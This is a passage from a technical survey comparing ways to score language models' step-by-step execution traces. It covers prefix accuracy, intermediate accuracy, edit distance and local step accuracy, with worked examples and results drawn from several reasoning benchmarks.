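Prefix accuracy's most obvious weakness is its dependence on where an error falls. Traces A and C each contain one arithmetic mistake, but they score 0.33 and 0.83. Trace B contains two and scores the same as A. A model that is reliable at everything except division will score near zero on a procedure that begins with a division and near one on a procedure that ends with a division. This effect averages out over a large set of random procedures, because the hard steps fall in different places, but not when every problem uses the same algorithm and the hard step is always in the same position.

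Prefix accuracy also gives no credit for recovery, even when it is deliberate. Suppose a model writes 13 at step 3 of the running example, corrects it to 12 on the next line and makes no other mistakes. Its states are 8, 16, 13, 12, 19, 38, 28. The correct prefix is still two steps long, but the trace now has seven lines, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. Trace A, which never corrects the error and ends on the wrong answer, scores higher, at 0.33.

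Whether this happens in practice depends on which text the researchers score. In ProcBench, the score would depend on whether GPT-4o kept or dropped the withdrawn 13 during conversion. L0-Bench lets reasoning models think at length before they write the trace, so they can correct themselves first without losing marks. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, completed 86.6 percent of the traces with its preliminary reasoning and 23.3 percent when Sun and colleagues made it skip that stage. The higher figure measures the model's execution after checking, and is little guide to how often it makes mistakes along the way. Shojaee and colleagues scored each complete list of moves in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's preliminary reasoning as a separate attempt. On puzzles of moderate size, they found that wrong attempts usually came first and the correct one late, a recovery that a single prefix score for the whole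 text would miss.

Counting correct steps up to the first error also penalizes a harmless slip as much as a serious error. In the failed traces, Sun and colleagues found that models often miscopied a list from one step to the next, repeating or losing items. An error like that corrupts the state and carries into every later step that uses the list. But they also found that GPT-4o and o3-mini often left out the last check of a loop's condition before leaving the loop. That check changes no variable, so the model can continue with all the right values, but the count still stops at the missing line. GPT-4o averaged 112.5 steps before its first error but completed only 76.4 percent of its traces, and Sun and colleagues found that it often failed towards the end by skipping steps.

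ProcBench's sorting task has a similar problem. The instructions tell the model to list the string after each swap and leave out steps where nothing changes. If a model includes one unchanged string, every later state moves down a line and the prefix ends there, even if the sorting is perfect. Sorting was among the hardest tasks for the seven models, and some of its low scores may come from this rule.

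Scorer errors have the same effect. If the conversion to JSON garbled one state in a hundred at random, flawless 25-step traces would average about 0.88 on prefix accuracy, but 0.99 on a score that marked each line separately.

Trace B shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model wrote down the wrong value or lost track of the right one. The earlier reading was that the model made two arithmetic mistakes in a row. But the 19 at step 4 is also what 12 + 7 gives, so the model may have computed 12, written 13 by mistake and continued from 12. The 19 is the only evidence of this, and a score that stops at the first error excludes it.

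## The case for counting every matching intermediate state

Stopping at the first error makes sense when every later state depends on the faulty one, but in many computations some later states are independent of it. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a Python function that takes five inputs, transforms each one separately and joins the results. The first transformation swaps capital and small letters, so 6WRtQO should become 6wrTqo, but the model wrote 6wrtqo. It then got the second, third and fifth inputs right, made an unrelated mistake on the fourth, and joined the pieces into a string that contained both mistakes. Its prefix accuracy is zero because its first state is wrong, even though three of its six states are correct and none of those three depends on the first.

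Intermediate accuracy gives credit for the three correct states. If t₁, …, t_N are the gold states and p₁, p₂, … the states the model writes, then

intermediate accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[pᵢ = tᵢ],

where the sum runs over all N gold states and a missing line counts as a mismatch. Trace A scores 2/6, Trace B 5/6 and Trace C 5/6. Only B's score differs from its prefix accuracy, which was 2/6. These figures include the last state. A scorer who left it out, because final-answer accuracy already covers it, would get 2/5, 4/5 and 5/5, and C would look flawless.

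### When a second mistake raises the score

Traces A and B contain the same first mistake. A scores 0.33, but B scores 0.83 because its second mistake cancels the first. Using intermediate accuracy to measure how reliably a model calculates would reward the model for the extra mistake.

The score of 5/6 is easier to defend if the 13 was only a slip in writing, because the trace then has exactly five correct lines and one wrong one.

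Matches can also occur by chance when a state has few possible values. Suppose a model makes its first error at step k, and each later state then matches the gold state with probability c. Its expected intermediate accuracy is

[(k − 1) + c(N − k)] / N.

For a 20-step trace whose states are all "true" or "false", with an error at step 5 and c = 0.5, this gives 0.575, while the prefix accuracy is 0.2. Chance matches are much rarer when the state is a long string or a large number.

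### Tag systems and step weights

After a mistake, a trace can return to the gold states without a second mistake. This happens in the tag systems that Wu and colleagues use for their benchmark, TMBench. In the earlier example, the row B A E E C becomes E E C D after the first step. If a model miscopies the new row as E A C D, the next step still produces the gold state, C D D. The system reads only the first symbol, E, appends a D and deletes the first two symbols, including the wrong A. This system halts after 18 steps, so if the model made no other mistake, its intermediate accuracy would be 17/18, or 0.94, and its prefix accuracy would be 0.

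Other copying errors disrupt later steps. If the wrong symbol reaches the front of the row, the system reads it and may append the wrong string. Dropping a symbol changes which symbols the system reads from then on.

TMBench contains 100 tag systems, each with five symbols and a limit of 30 steps. Wu and colleagues take ACC(i), the share of predictions at step i that are correct, and combine the values for all steps into a step-weighted accuracy:

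SWA = Σ wᵢ ACC(i) / Σ wᵢ.

With uniform weights, wᵢ = 1, every step counts equally, but with linear weights, wᵢ = i, step 30 counts thirty times as much as step 1, because Wu and colleagues want to emphasize the later steps.

Treating Traces A, B and C as a test of three problems gives the following values.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with the gold state | A, B, C | A, B, C | C | B, C | B, C | B |
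| ACC(i) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The uniform score is the sum of the bottom row divided by 6, which is 4/6, or 0.67. The linear score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 + 5 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3) / 21 = 12/21, or 0.57.

Linear weights also break the tie between B and C. Scored separately, B gets 18/21, or 0.86, and C gets 15/21, or 0.71, although B contains two arithmetic mistakes and C only one. An early mistake lowers the score only a little if the trace returns to the gold states, while a mistake on the last line lowers it by the most that a single step can. This is strange if the aim is to measure how well a model executes each step, but more reasonable if the later states matter more to the user.

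The choice of weights changed the ranking of some of the models Wu and colleagues tested, all from 2024 and 2025. The pass rate in the table is the share of runs without any error.

| Model | Uniform weights | Linear weights | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6 | 96.2 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 45 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7 | 46.8 | 16 |
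| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.6 | 29.6 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 18.4 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 37.1 | 30.5 | 7 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scores slightly higher than o3-mini with uniform weights but far lower with linear weights. For 30-step runs, the average position of the correct states is 15.5 times the linear score divided by the uniform score, or about step 7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and step 13 for o3-mini. Gemini 1.5 Pro got more of the early states right but fewer of the later ones.

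Ranking the models by pass rate changes the order again. Qwen2.5-72B completed slightly more runs than Qwen3-30B-A3B, 19 against 16, but matched far fewer states overall. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 55 of the 100 systems, and the pass rate counts all of these runs as zero, even though about half of the states in them were correct.

Wu and colleagues support TMBench by showing that, across 12 models, its pass rate has a correlation of 0.88 with the average score on three harder reasoning tests, two in mathematics and one in science. Because this correlation uses the pass rate, it is not evidence for giving credit after an error. They also tested how long Gemini 2.5 Pro could continue before failing, in ten runs of up to 1,000 steps. The earliest failure came at step 16 and the latest at step 683.

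### Comparing states with answers in Python programs

Wang and colleagues use intermediate accuracy to look for right answers reached through wrong intermediate steps. They use CRUXEval-O, where a model predicts the output of a short Python function. A language model first adds print statements to each function after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. The Python interpreter then runs the expanded program to produce the gold states, and the tested model must predict each printed line.

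| Model | Final-answer accuracy (%) | Intermediate accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepCodeReasoner | 91.6 | 80.7 | 10.9 |
| CodeReasoner-7B | 85.6 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' model, rewarded for answers only | 84.5 | 66.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.2 | 51.2 | 24.0 |
| CODEI/O-7B | 62.5 | 56.8 | 5.7 |

CodeReasoner-7B learned from rewards for correct answers, while StepCodeReasoner also received rewards for correct intermediate states. Wang and colleagues say the 22-point gap between CodeReasoner-7B's two scores confirms that correct answers can hide flawed reasoning. The gap for StepCodeReasoner is 11 points.

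The gap sets only a minimum on the share of right answers that come with wrong states. This minimum can be calculated if both scores come from the same runs and every function counts equally. Even if CodeReasoner-7B got every state wrong whenever its answer was wrong, its right answers would have only 63.5/85.6, or 74 percent, of their states correct on average, so at least a quarter of them would contain a wrong state. The same calculation gives at least 12 percent for StepCodeReasoner.

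Both assumptions are open to doubt. CodeReasoner-7B's answers and states may come from separate runs, because its 85.6 percent is also its score in the paper's main comparison, where Wang and colleagues say the other models do not use intermediate traces. The figures are also not entirely consistent, since the model rewarded only for answers scores 84.5 percent here and 88.0 percent on the same benchmark elsewhere in the paper. StepCodeReasoner was also trained to predict printed lines in exactly this format, which may explain part of its lead on the states.

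In one of the paper's worked cases, the model gave the right answer after writing wrong states in the same run. It traced the function with five inputs and got the first three states right and the next three wrong, for an intermediate accuracy of 3/6. The wrong states included the joined string that the function returns. The model then gave a different string as its answer, which was correct, so the answer didn't come from the states it had written.

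The score covers only a small part of each computation, because the functions have an average of 3.2 print statements and Wang and colleagues put none inside loops, to keep the traces short. A loop of a hundred rounds therefore contributes one state, printed after the loop ends. If a model makes an error in round 3 but still writes the right value at the end, the error doesn't affect the score.

### Following the dependencies

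Matching states by position treats a computation as a list, even when it branches. Liu and colleagues instead use a graph for LogiNumSynth, which generates puzzles that combine logic with arithmetic. Each puzzle contains facts about invented people, such as the value of one of Arvie's attributes or a relationship between Arvie and Ruperta, and rules that derive new facts from old ones. If certain facts hold, a rule might set another attribute to 4 times a known value minus 67, or to the smaller of two such results.

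The generator works backwards from the question. It creates a rule that would produce the answer, then the facts that rule needs, then rules that would produce some of those facts, and so on until the chain is deep enough. It rejects any new fact or rule that would give an attribute two values. Finally, it works forwards through the graph to compute every gold conclusion and adds irrelevant facts and rules as distractions.

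Liu and colleagues call their score "process accuracy". It works as follows:

1. The tested model reasons freely and then writes a summary with one line per conclusion, naming the rule, the facts and the earlier conclusions it used.
2. A text parser and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, both extract these lines, and the scorer cross-checks the two versions. Qwen3-8B runs at temperature zero, without preliminary reasoning, and has to produce JSON.
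3. For each line, the scorer checks that the cited facts and conclusions satisfy the rule's conditions and that the new conclusion is correct.
4. A chain that is correct throughout and reaches the right answer scores 1, even if it differs from the gold chain. If the answer is wrong, the score is the number of gold conclusions that the model correctly derived, divided by the total number of gold conclusions.

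The written rules don't cover a right answer with a faulty chain, but the paper's worked cases give these partial credit too.

In one case, a model had to derive six conclusions and got only the last wrong, adding 48 instead of subtracting it, so it scored 5/6. It had worked through the branches in a different order from the gold trace, which is harmless because the branches don't depend on one another. A comparison by position would have given it 0/6, since none of its conclusions matched the gold conclusion on the same line.

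Another case resembles Trace B. The model computed one of Arvie's values as 26,047 instead of 25,913. The last rule took the smaller of −69 and 88 times this value minus 96, so the answer was −69 either way. Four of the five conclusions matched the gold ones, but the score was 0.6, not 0.8, because the final −69 was computed from a wrong value and received no credit.

By the same logic, Trace B would score 2/6, because its 19, 38 and 28 all depend on the wrong 13. The method gives the same score as prefix accuracy in an unbranched chain like the running example, but when the task branches, it still gives credit for conclusions that don't depend on the error.

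### Results on the logic puzzles

Liu and colleagues tested 29 models, the newest from August 2025. The easy set uses small numbers and chains one to three levels deep. The hard set has four to six levels, two or three conditions per rule, and numbers between −100 and 100. They tested only the two best models on the extreme set, which has seven to ten levels and three to six conditions per rule. Each table cell gives process accuracy, then final-answer accuracy, in percent, for prompts without worked examples.

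| Model | Easy set | Hard set | Extreme set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini | 98.40 / 99.60 | 79.72 / 94.40 | 23.23 / 54.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.87 / 99.00 | 76.35 / 92.60 | 12.27 / 38.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.07 / 98.40 | 30.93 / 68.00 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.97 / 91.60 | 13.49 / 72.20 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 77.43 / 92.00 | 5.12 / 38.80 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.87 / 50.20 | 0.83 / 5.00 | not tested |

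The choice of score again affects the ranking. On the hard set, Qwen3-32B gave more correct answers than DeepSeek-V3, but its process accuracy was less than half of DeepSeek-V3's.

The process score here is almost always lower than the answer score, although partial credit for correct steps in failed runs would normally push it higher. On the extreme set, GPT5-mini's right answers averaged at most 42 percent for process accuracy (23.23/54.75), assuming its wrong answers earned nothing. The same calculation gives 84 percent on the hard set.

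Liu and colleagues identify three kinds of error behind right answers from individual cases. Sometimes a model applies a rule incorrectly, by citing an irrelevant fact or leaving out a necessary one, but still reaches the correct conclusion. Sometimes it miscalculates and a later operation hides the mistake, as with the −69. Sometimes it reaches a wrong intermediate conclusion, often because it confuses two names or reverses a relationship, but still gives the correct answer. They don't report how common each kind is.

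A model can make an error in citing facts and still get every value right. In one case, a model omitted one fact from the list it cited for its first value, 52, which was correct. All four of its conclusions matched the gold ones, so it would score 4/4 if conclusions were compared without regard to order. Its process accuracy was 0.5, because neither the 52 nor the final answer that used it earned credit. The missing citation is a real fault for an auditor who has to retrace the argument, but it is weak evidence that the model computed anything incorrectly.

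The required format probably explains some of the lowest scores. On the easy set, Phi4-mini-reasoning answered 65.20 percent of the puzzles correctly but had a process accuracy of only 4.80 percent. It is unlikely to have solved that many short puzzles with almost no correct steps. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are more direct evidence. When its prompt included three worked examples, its process accuracy on the easy set rose from 12.97 to 31.53 percent, while its answer accuracy rose by less than four points. The examples seem to have helped it write the summary more than solve the puzzles.

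GPT5-mini scored 98.40 percent on the easy set, so it could clearly follow the format, and its decline on the harder sets is better evidence of faulty reasoning, though not conclusive. Rules with up to six conditions require longer lists of facts, and a model that omits one fact gets no credit for the resulting conclusion or any that depend on it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that extraction errors are more likely when the steps are long and refer back to one another.

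### Traces of unequal length

Matching by position also undercounts correct states when a model writes an extra line. Suppose a model repeats the 16 in the running example but otherwise makes no mistake, writing 8, 16, 16, 12, 19, 38, 28. Every state after the repetition is one line later than in the gold trace, so only the first two lines match. Intermediate accuracy is 2/6, the same as for Trace A, which ends on the wrong answer.

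Alignment avoids this problem by allowing gaps. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a normalized edit distance between 0 and 1:

NED = Lev(written trace, gold trace) / max(N, M).

Here, M is the number of lines the model wrote. The written trace matches the gold one after the repeated 16 is deleted, so the distance is 1/7. The table shows 1 minus the distance, so that higher scores are better.

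| Trace | States written | Matching by position | 1 − NED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a line | 8, 16, 16, 12, 19, 38, 28 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Skips a line | 8, 16, 19, 38, 28 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Corrects itself | 8, 16, 13, 12, 19, 38, 28 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Trace A | 8, 16, 13, 20, 40, 30 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Trace B | 8, 16, 13, 19, 38, 28 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

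Matching by position gives the first four traces the same score, although Trace A goes wrong and stays wrong while the other three reach the right answer. Alignment separates Trace A from the rest and gives credit when a model corrects itself. But Trace B, which reaches the right answer only because its mistakes cancel out, still scores 0.83. A related measure, the length of the longest common subsequence, counts the states that appear in both traces in the same order, and some researchers use it as a training reward.

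*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses normalized edit distance to evaluate small models that solve school mathematics problems with a calculator. The models write a sequence of labelled actions, such as planning, calling the calculator, verifying a result and answering. A rule-based program produces the gold sequence from existing written solutions, with the arithmetic already marked. One edit distance compares the types of action, and another compares the types of arithmetic operation.

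Neither distance depends on the numbers used in the calculations. Traces A, B and C would all have an operation distance of zero, because each one adds, multiplies, subtracts, adds, multiplies and subtracts in the gold order. In Dixit and colleagues' set-up, the calculator does the arithmetic, so the model is more likely to fail by entering the wrong numbers. If it subtracts the wrong quantity, the distance is still zero. A correct solution that adds two prices in one calculation instead of two scores worse because it is shorter.

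For Falcon-H1R-7B, the action distance fell from 0.48 to 0.29 after training on the gold sequences, and to 0.21 after further training with rewards. The operation distance fell from 0.55 to 0.34 and then to 0.26. Final-answer accuracy rose from 77.40 to 79.06 and then to 85.96 percent. The first stage brought most of the improvement in structure but only a small part of the improvement in answers, so a trace can become much more like the gold one without the answers improving to the same degree.

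Dixit and colleagues also report a "Process Score", which is not a score of correct steps at all. It is

0.4 × format + 0.2 × verification + 0.2 × brevity + 0.2 × final answer present − 0.5 × premature answer,

limited to values between 0 and 1. Format is the share of structural checks that the trace passes, such as whether each calculator call has exactly one result. The other terms are 1 or 0. Verification is 1 if the trace contains a verifying action, whether or not that action finds anything. A tidy, short trace can therefore score 1 with the wrong quantities in every calculation. The score's correlation with correct answers was 0.37. Given one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, the right one would have the higher Process Score about 69 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

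## The case for judging each step from the model's own previous state

A wrong value in a trace can be a new mistake or the correct result of working from an earlier one. In Trace A, only the 13 is a new mistake, and the later values follow correctly from it. Examiners often treat the two cases differently. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* includes "error carried forward", meaning a learner who carries a wrong value into later working can still earn marks if that working is correct.

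Local step accuracy applies this rule to language models. With pᵢ and fᵢ as before, and p₀ for the given starting state,

local step accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[pᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ₋₁)].

The gold states don't appear in the formula. A scorer needs only the starting state, the rules and the lines that the model wrote.

| Trace | Prefix accuracy | Intermediate accuracy | Local step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/6 | 2/6 | 5/6 |
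| B | 2/6 | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| C | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Traces A and C each lose one mark for one mistake, and B loses two marks for two mistakes. B therefore ranks last, although it is the only trace with the right answer.

The gap between A's 5/6 and its prefix accuracy of 2/6 would be wider in a longer trace. If the trace had 100 steps and the only mistake was still at step 3, the scores would be 99 and 2 percent. The 99 percent is the better guide to how often the model makes a mistake, while prefix accuracy better reflects how much of its output someone can use.

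### New errors and inherited ones

*Faith and Fate* (2023) gives an early formal version of the distinction. It treats a computation as a graph in which each value depends on earlier ones and defines three kinds of error. A local error is a wrong computation from correct inputs. A propagation error is a correct computation from wrong inputs. A restoration error is a wrong computation that still produces the correct value. Trace A has one local error and three propagation errors, and the 19 in Trace B is a restoration error.

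These categories don't cover every case. The 38 and 28 at the end of Trace B have correct values, correct inputs and correct arithmetic, but they descend from the wrong 13, so they are neither fully correct nor any of the three kinds of error. There is also no category for a step that adds a new mistake to an old one and gets a wrong value. Local step accuracy covers both cases, since it depends only on whether the step itself is right.

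When the researchers tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem, propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They concluded that the models could perform single steps but failed to combine them. The ratio is weak evidence for this, because one early mistake in a long chain turns every step that depends on it into a propagation error, however well the model combines steps.

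*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) applies the same distinction to written mathematical solutions. It uses "native error" for a mistake within a step and "accumulation error" for a valid step with a wrong premise.

The distinction also matters when researchers test whether a model can detect its own errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) compares four models' confidence in each step with labels that mark every step from the first error onwards as off-track. High confidence in a later step can be justified even though the step is labelled off-track, because it is often a valid deduction from the earlier wrong value. The labels also depend heavily on position. Given one off-track step and one on-track step, guessing that the one with the higher step number is off-track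 is right 69 to 74 percent of the time.

### When a model cannot return to the gold trace

In some tasks, a comparison with the gold trace can't measure anything after the first error. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, had models work through chains of up to eight tool calls. At each call, the model must pass the number it has just received to one tool if the number is even and to another if it is odd. The tool returns a new number, computed by a formula that is hidden from the model.

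Suppose a model picks the wrong tool at the second call. It then receives a number that doesn't occur in the gold trace, and the gold numbers for the remaining calls depend on tools it hasn't used. Its chance of producing one of them by coincidence is about 1 in 100,000. Unsurprisingly, none of the 869 steps that followed an error matched the gold trace. Noorain and colleagues point out that a model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have produced the same result as one that never did.

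They then rescored the stored outputs using what they call "conditional-on-state scoring", which counts a call as correct if it follows from the number the model actually had. Steps before the first error scored the same under both methods, as they should. After an error, Llama 3.1 8B was 15 percent less likely to get a step right than before it, and ALLaM 2 7B, another small model, was 32 percent less likely. When scored against the gold trace, both had appeared to drop by 100 percent.

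The uncertainty is large, with ranges of 2 to 27 percent for Llama and 7 to 50 percent for ALLaM. ALLaM also tended to apply the even-or-odd rule backwards, so it was barely performing the task. Task length may explain part of Llama's loss, because most steps after an error come from long chains, and Llama did worse on long chains even with a correct history. The three larger models made too few mistakes for the effect to be measured. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, made none in 298 steps.

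The argument is strongest for tasks like this one, where something outside the model supplies the next value. In the running example, the prompt contains everything needed to compute the gold states, so a model can go back and recover after a mistake. Comparing its states with the gold trace can detect this recovery.

Noorain and colleagues still use agreement with the gold trace for their main results. Conditional scoring takes more work to program, has no single right answer for each call, and makes systems harder to compare. A high score also no longer means that the model completed the task.

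### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues ran the largest experiment with local checks, testing 15 models on 55,000 arithmetic procedures. Each procedure starts from two numbers and defines new values one by one, for example S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2, S5 = S4 / S2. The procedures range from 5 to 95 steps in increments of 10. Some use a single operation throughout, and others mix all four.

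The researchers also varied how far back each step's inputs can come from. With a look-back of 1, each step after the first combines the previous value with the second starting number. With a look-back of 7, it combines any two numbers chosen from the last seven values and that starting number. A longer look-back requires the model to find the right values among several similar ones, but doesn't make the arithmetic more complicated.

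The average share of correct first answers across all 15 models fell from 63 percent on 5-step procedures to 20 percent on 95-step ones. Large numbers explain only part of the decline, since accuracy fell from 59.6 percent on the shortest procedures to 33.6 percent on the longest even where every intermediate value stayed below 100.

Panda and colleagues extracted the first value that a model wrote for each variable and checked it against the model's own earlier values. In addition to the 0.1 percent tolerance, they allowed a difference of one unit in the last digit written. The correct prefix fell from 88.8 percent at 5 steps to 28.4 percent at 95.

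The prefix grew from about 4 steps to about 27 in absolute terms, so the falling percentage doesn't by itself show that models execute each step less reliably in longer procedures.

These averages cover the ten models that showed intermediate values in at least half of their outputs, none with more than about 30 billion parameters. The strongest models are missing because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seldom showed its steps and the researchers had stored only some of the outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. The latter two models had correct prefixes above 99 percent on two of the easier sets of procedures, for which the researchers had outputs from every model.

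### Why the local check gave a lower figure

Panda and colleagues also compared the values directly with the gold trace. The prefix that matched the trace fell from 94.7 to 36.1 percent, but was higher than the locally checked prefix at both lengths. That seems backwards, since only the comparison with the gold trace counts inherited errors.

This is because the two figures use different tolerances. The comparison with the gold trace allowed an error of 1 percent, ten times what the local check allowed. When both allowed about 0.1 percent, the local check gave the higher prefix for all 15 models. For Qwen3-14B, for instance, the prefix was 55.9 percent with the local check and 51.1 percent with the gold trace.

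The remaining difference comes mainly from rounding. Suppose two gold values are 10.044 and 10.006, and a model writes 10.04 and 10.01. Both are within 0.1 percent of the gold values. If the next step subtracts one from the other, the model gets 0.03, while the gold value is 0.038. The subtraction is correct for the numbers the model wrote but 21 percent away from the gold value. A local check accepts this step, but a comparison with the gold trace marks it as the first error. This is a practical reason to use local checks even when the scorer stops at the first error.

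The tolerance mattered far more for some models than others. The last three columns of the table give each type of first error as a percentage of the outputs that showed intermediate values.

| Model | Correct prefix, 0.1% tolerance | Correct prefix, 1% tolerance | Arithmetic error | Wrong operand | Skipped step or early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 51.7 | 85.1 | 58.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
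| Ministral 3 14B | 52.0 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.9 | 67.4 | 34.7 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 42.3 | 43.0 | 31.5 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| Sarvam-30B | 42.2 | 42.7 | 19.4 | 16.5 | 30.7 |

Magistral seems only moderately better than Nemotron at the strict tolerance, but at a 1 percent tolerance its correct prefix is twice as long as Nemotron's. Many of Magistral's errors were small approximations, which a calculator would prevent. Nemotron more often combined the wrong values, which a calculator would not correct.

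Arithmetic errors were the most common kind of first error overall. But errors in keeping track of the computation (wrong operands, misordered operands and skipped steps) rose from 22.5 percent of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3 percent in the longest. Wrong operands alone rose from 14.8 percent of first errors at a look-back of 1 to between 22 and 26 percent at greater look-backs. Some of these may be misclassified arithmetic errors. The checker labels an error a wrong operand if other available values would give the model's result, and an arithmetic error is more likely to match by chance when more values are available.

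Look-back affected the correct prefix less, and the effect levelled off early. On procedures with mixed operations, the prefix fell from 46.3 percent at a look-back of 1 to 37.2 percent at 4, and was 37.6 percent at 7.

For seven of the ten models, between 12 and 20 percent of all examples had a right answer and at least one wrong step. Ministral and Magistral had the two highest figures. They also gained most from the looser tolerance, so some of their wrong steps were probably approximation errors too small to change the answer.

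Panda and colleagues check steps locally, but their score, like the other prefix scores, stops at the first failure. For most models, the typical first failure came between 10 and 40 percent of the way through a procedure. The experiment therefore shows in detail how models first go wrong, but not how well they continue afterwards.

### Turn accuracy in simple machines

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* scores the steps after an error. The model simulates a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table of rules for moving between them. In each turn, the model receives an action and writes the new state. For example, the action "red" might move the machine from the state "cat" to the state "desk". The names have no useful meaning, so the model can't guess the next state from general knowledge.

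"Turn accuracy" is the same as local step accuracy when each turn contains one action. "Task accuracy" requires every turn so far to be correct, so one wrong turn makes it zero for every later turn.

The researchers tested Qwen models of different sizes on a machine with four states and five actions. Larger models did better on both measures, though the best had a task accuracy of only about 50 percent. In the smaller models, turn accuracy declined as the conversation went on. Inherited errors can't explain this decline, because turn accuracy scores each step from the model's own previous state. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to make new mistakes when its earlier ones are in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues had reported the same effect in their running-sum task, using the same two measures. The decline alone doesn't establish this effect, since the conversation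 also gets longer with every turn.

A single average for a whole trace can be misleading. If a model gets 98 percent of its steps right before its first error and 80 percent after it, its average depends on how early that error occurs. Reporting separate figures for the steps before and after the first error avoids this problem.

The same study compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had two states and 40 actions, and the other had 40 states and two actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of about 50 percent on the first machine and 100 percent on the second. The researchers think the model struggled to find the right rule among the 40 very similar rules for each state of the first machine.

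The result is more striking because guessing is much easier with two states. A model that picked states at random would have a turn accuracy of about 50 percent on the first machine and 2.5 percent on the second. Local step accuracy therefore has the same weakness as the other scores when a state has few possible values. A score of 60 percent is close to chance on the first machine but far above it on the second.

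Performance also collapsed when each turn contained two actions instead of one. It improved greatly when the model could reason before answering and write down the state after the first action. Turn accuracy scores only the state at the end of the turn, so it can't show which of the two actions caused a failure.

### Drift and recovery

A model can lose marks for correcting an earlier mistake, as in step 4 of Trace B. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* deals with this by scoring each state twice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations by naming operations such as "subtract 13 from both sides" and writing the current equation at regular intervals. An equation is "anchored" if it follows from the model's previous equation and the operations since then. It is "cumulative" if it follows from the original equation and all the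 operations so far, regardless of what the model wrote in between.

For example, the model has 2x + 13 = 33 and subtracts 13 from both sides, but writes 2x = 22 instead of 2x = 20. The next step is to divide both sides by 2. If the model writes x = 11, the new equation is correct by the anchored definition and wrong by the cumulative one. The model has drifted, because it carried the mistake forward. If it writes x = 10, the results are reversed, and the model has recovered.

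In the running example, where the operations are fixed, the anchored score equals local step accuracy and the cumulative score equals intermediate accuracy. Trace A has an anchored score of 5/6 and a cumulative score of 2/6, which indicates drift. Trace B scores 4/6 and 5/6, which indicates recovery. Trace C scores 5/6 on both because its mistake is in the last step.

The difference between the averages can hide recoveries. A model that produced Traces A and B would have recovered from one of its two early mistakes, but its anchored total would be 9/12 and its cumulative total 7/12, which suggests drift. An uncorrected mistake widens the gap at every later step, while a recovery narrows it only once. Counting how many mistakes a model recovers from would be more informative than comparing the averages.

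In the equation task, models that wrote the equation after every operation mostly drifted. The less often a model wrote it, the more likely it was to recover. When the researchers replaced an equation in the working with one from a different problem, models that frequently wrote the equation tended to solve the replacement, which shows that they were working from the most recent line.

Recovery was not a sign of a better model here. Without deliberate interference, the model that wrote every equation solved 97.3 percent of the problems, and the model that wrote none solved 58.7 percent. A model drifts when it relies on its own written state, which is a good method if that state is usually right. If a model often recovers without explaining the correction, it may not be using its written states to reach the answer.

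### Which rule the model should have followed

When the model also has to write down the operation, it must choose the right one and then carry it out. The anchored score uses whatever operation the model named, because an equation can be solved in many ways. Panda and colleagues instead use the operation that the procedure prescribes, so a model that adds when it should multiply gets the step wrong even if it adds correctly.

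*Debugging code world models* shows how much this can matter. A model trained on program execution had to follow a list of commands that rearrange the values of five variables, writing each command and then the new values. Its accuracy collapsed on lists of more than 64 commands. Most failures began when the model wrote a command that was not the next one in the list. When the researchers inserted the correct command at every step and left the model to update the values, it was still 90 percent accurate after 128 steps.

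Most of these failed traces would have received a high local score based on the commands the model wrote, because the model made the correct updates for the commands it had miscopied. A score based on the program's commands would have counted the copying mistakes as errors. Scoring copying and updating separately would have located the problem without a second experiment.

### Correct steps on the wrong problem

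The most serious objection to local step accuracy is that a model can score almost perfectly while solving a different problem. Suppose it misreads the starting number in the running example as 6 instead of 5 and writes 9, 18, 14, 21, 42, 32. Only the first step is wrong, so its local step accuracy is 5/6, but none of its six states is correct.

The wrong problem may also be easier than the right one. If a model mistakenly writes 0 near the start of a series of 95 multiplications, every later product is 0, and the model can get 94 of the 95 steps right without doing any more real arithmetic. A model that avoided the mistake would have to multiply increasingly large numbers and would probably make more errors.

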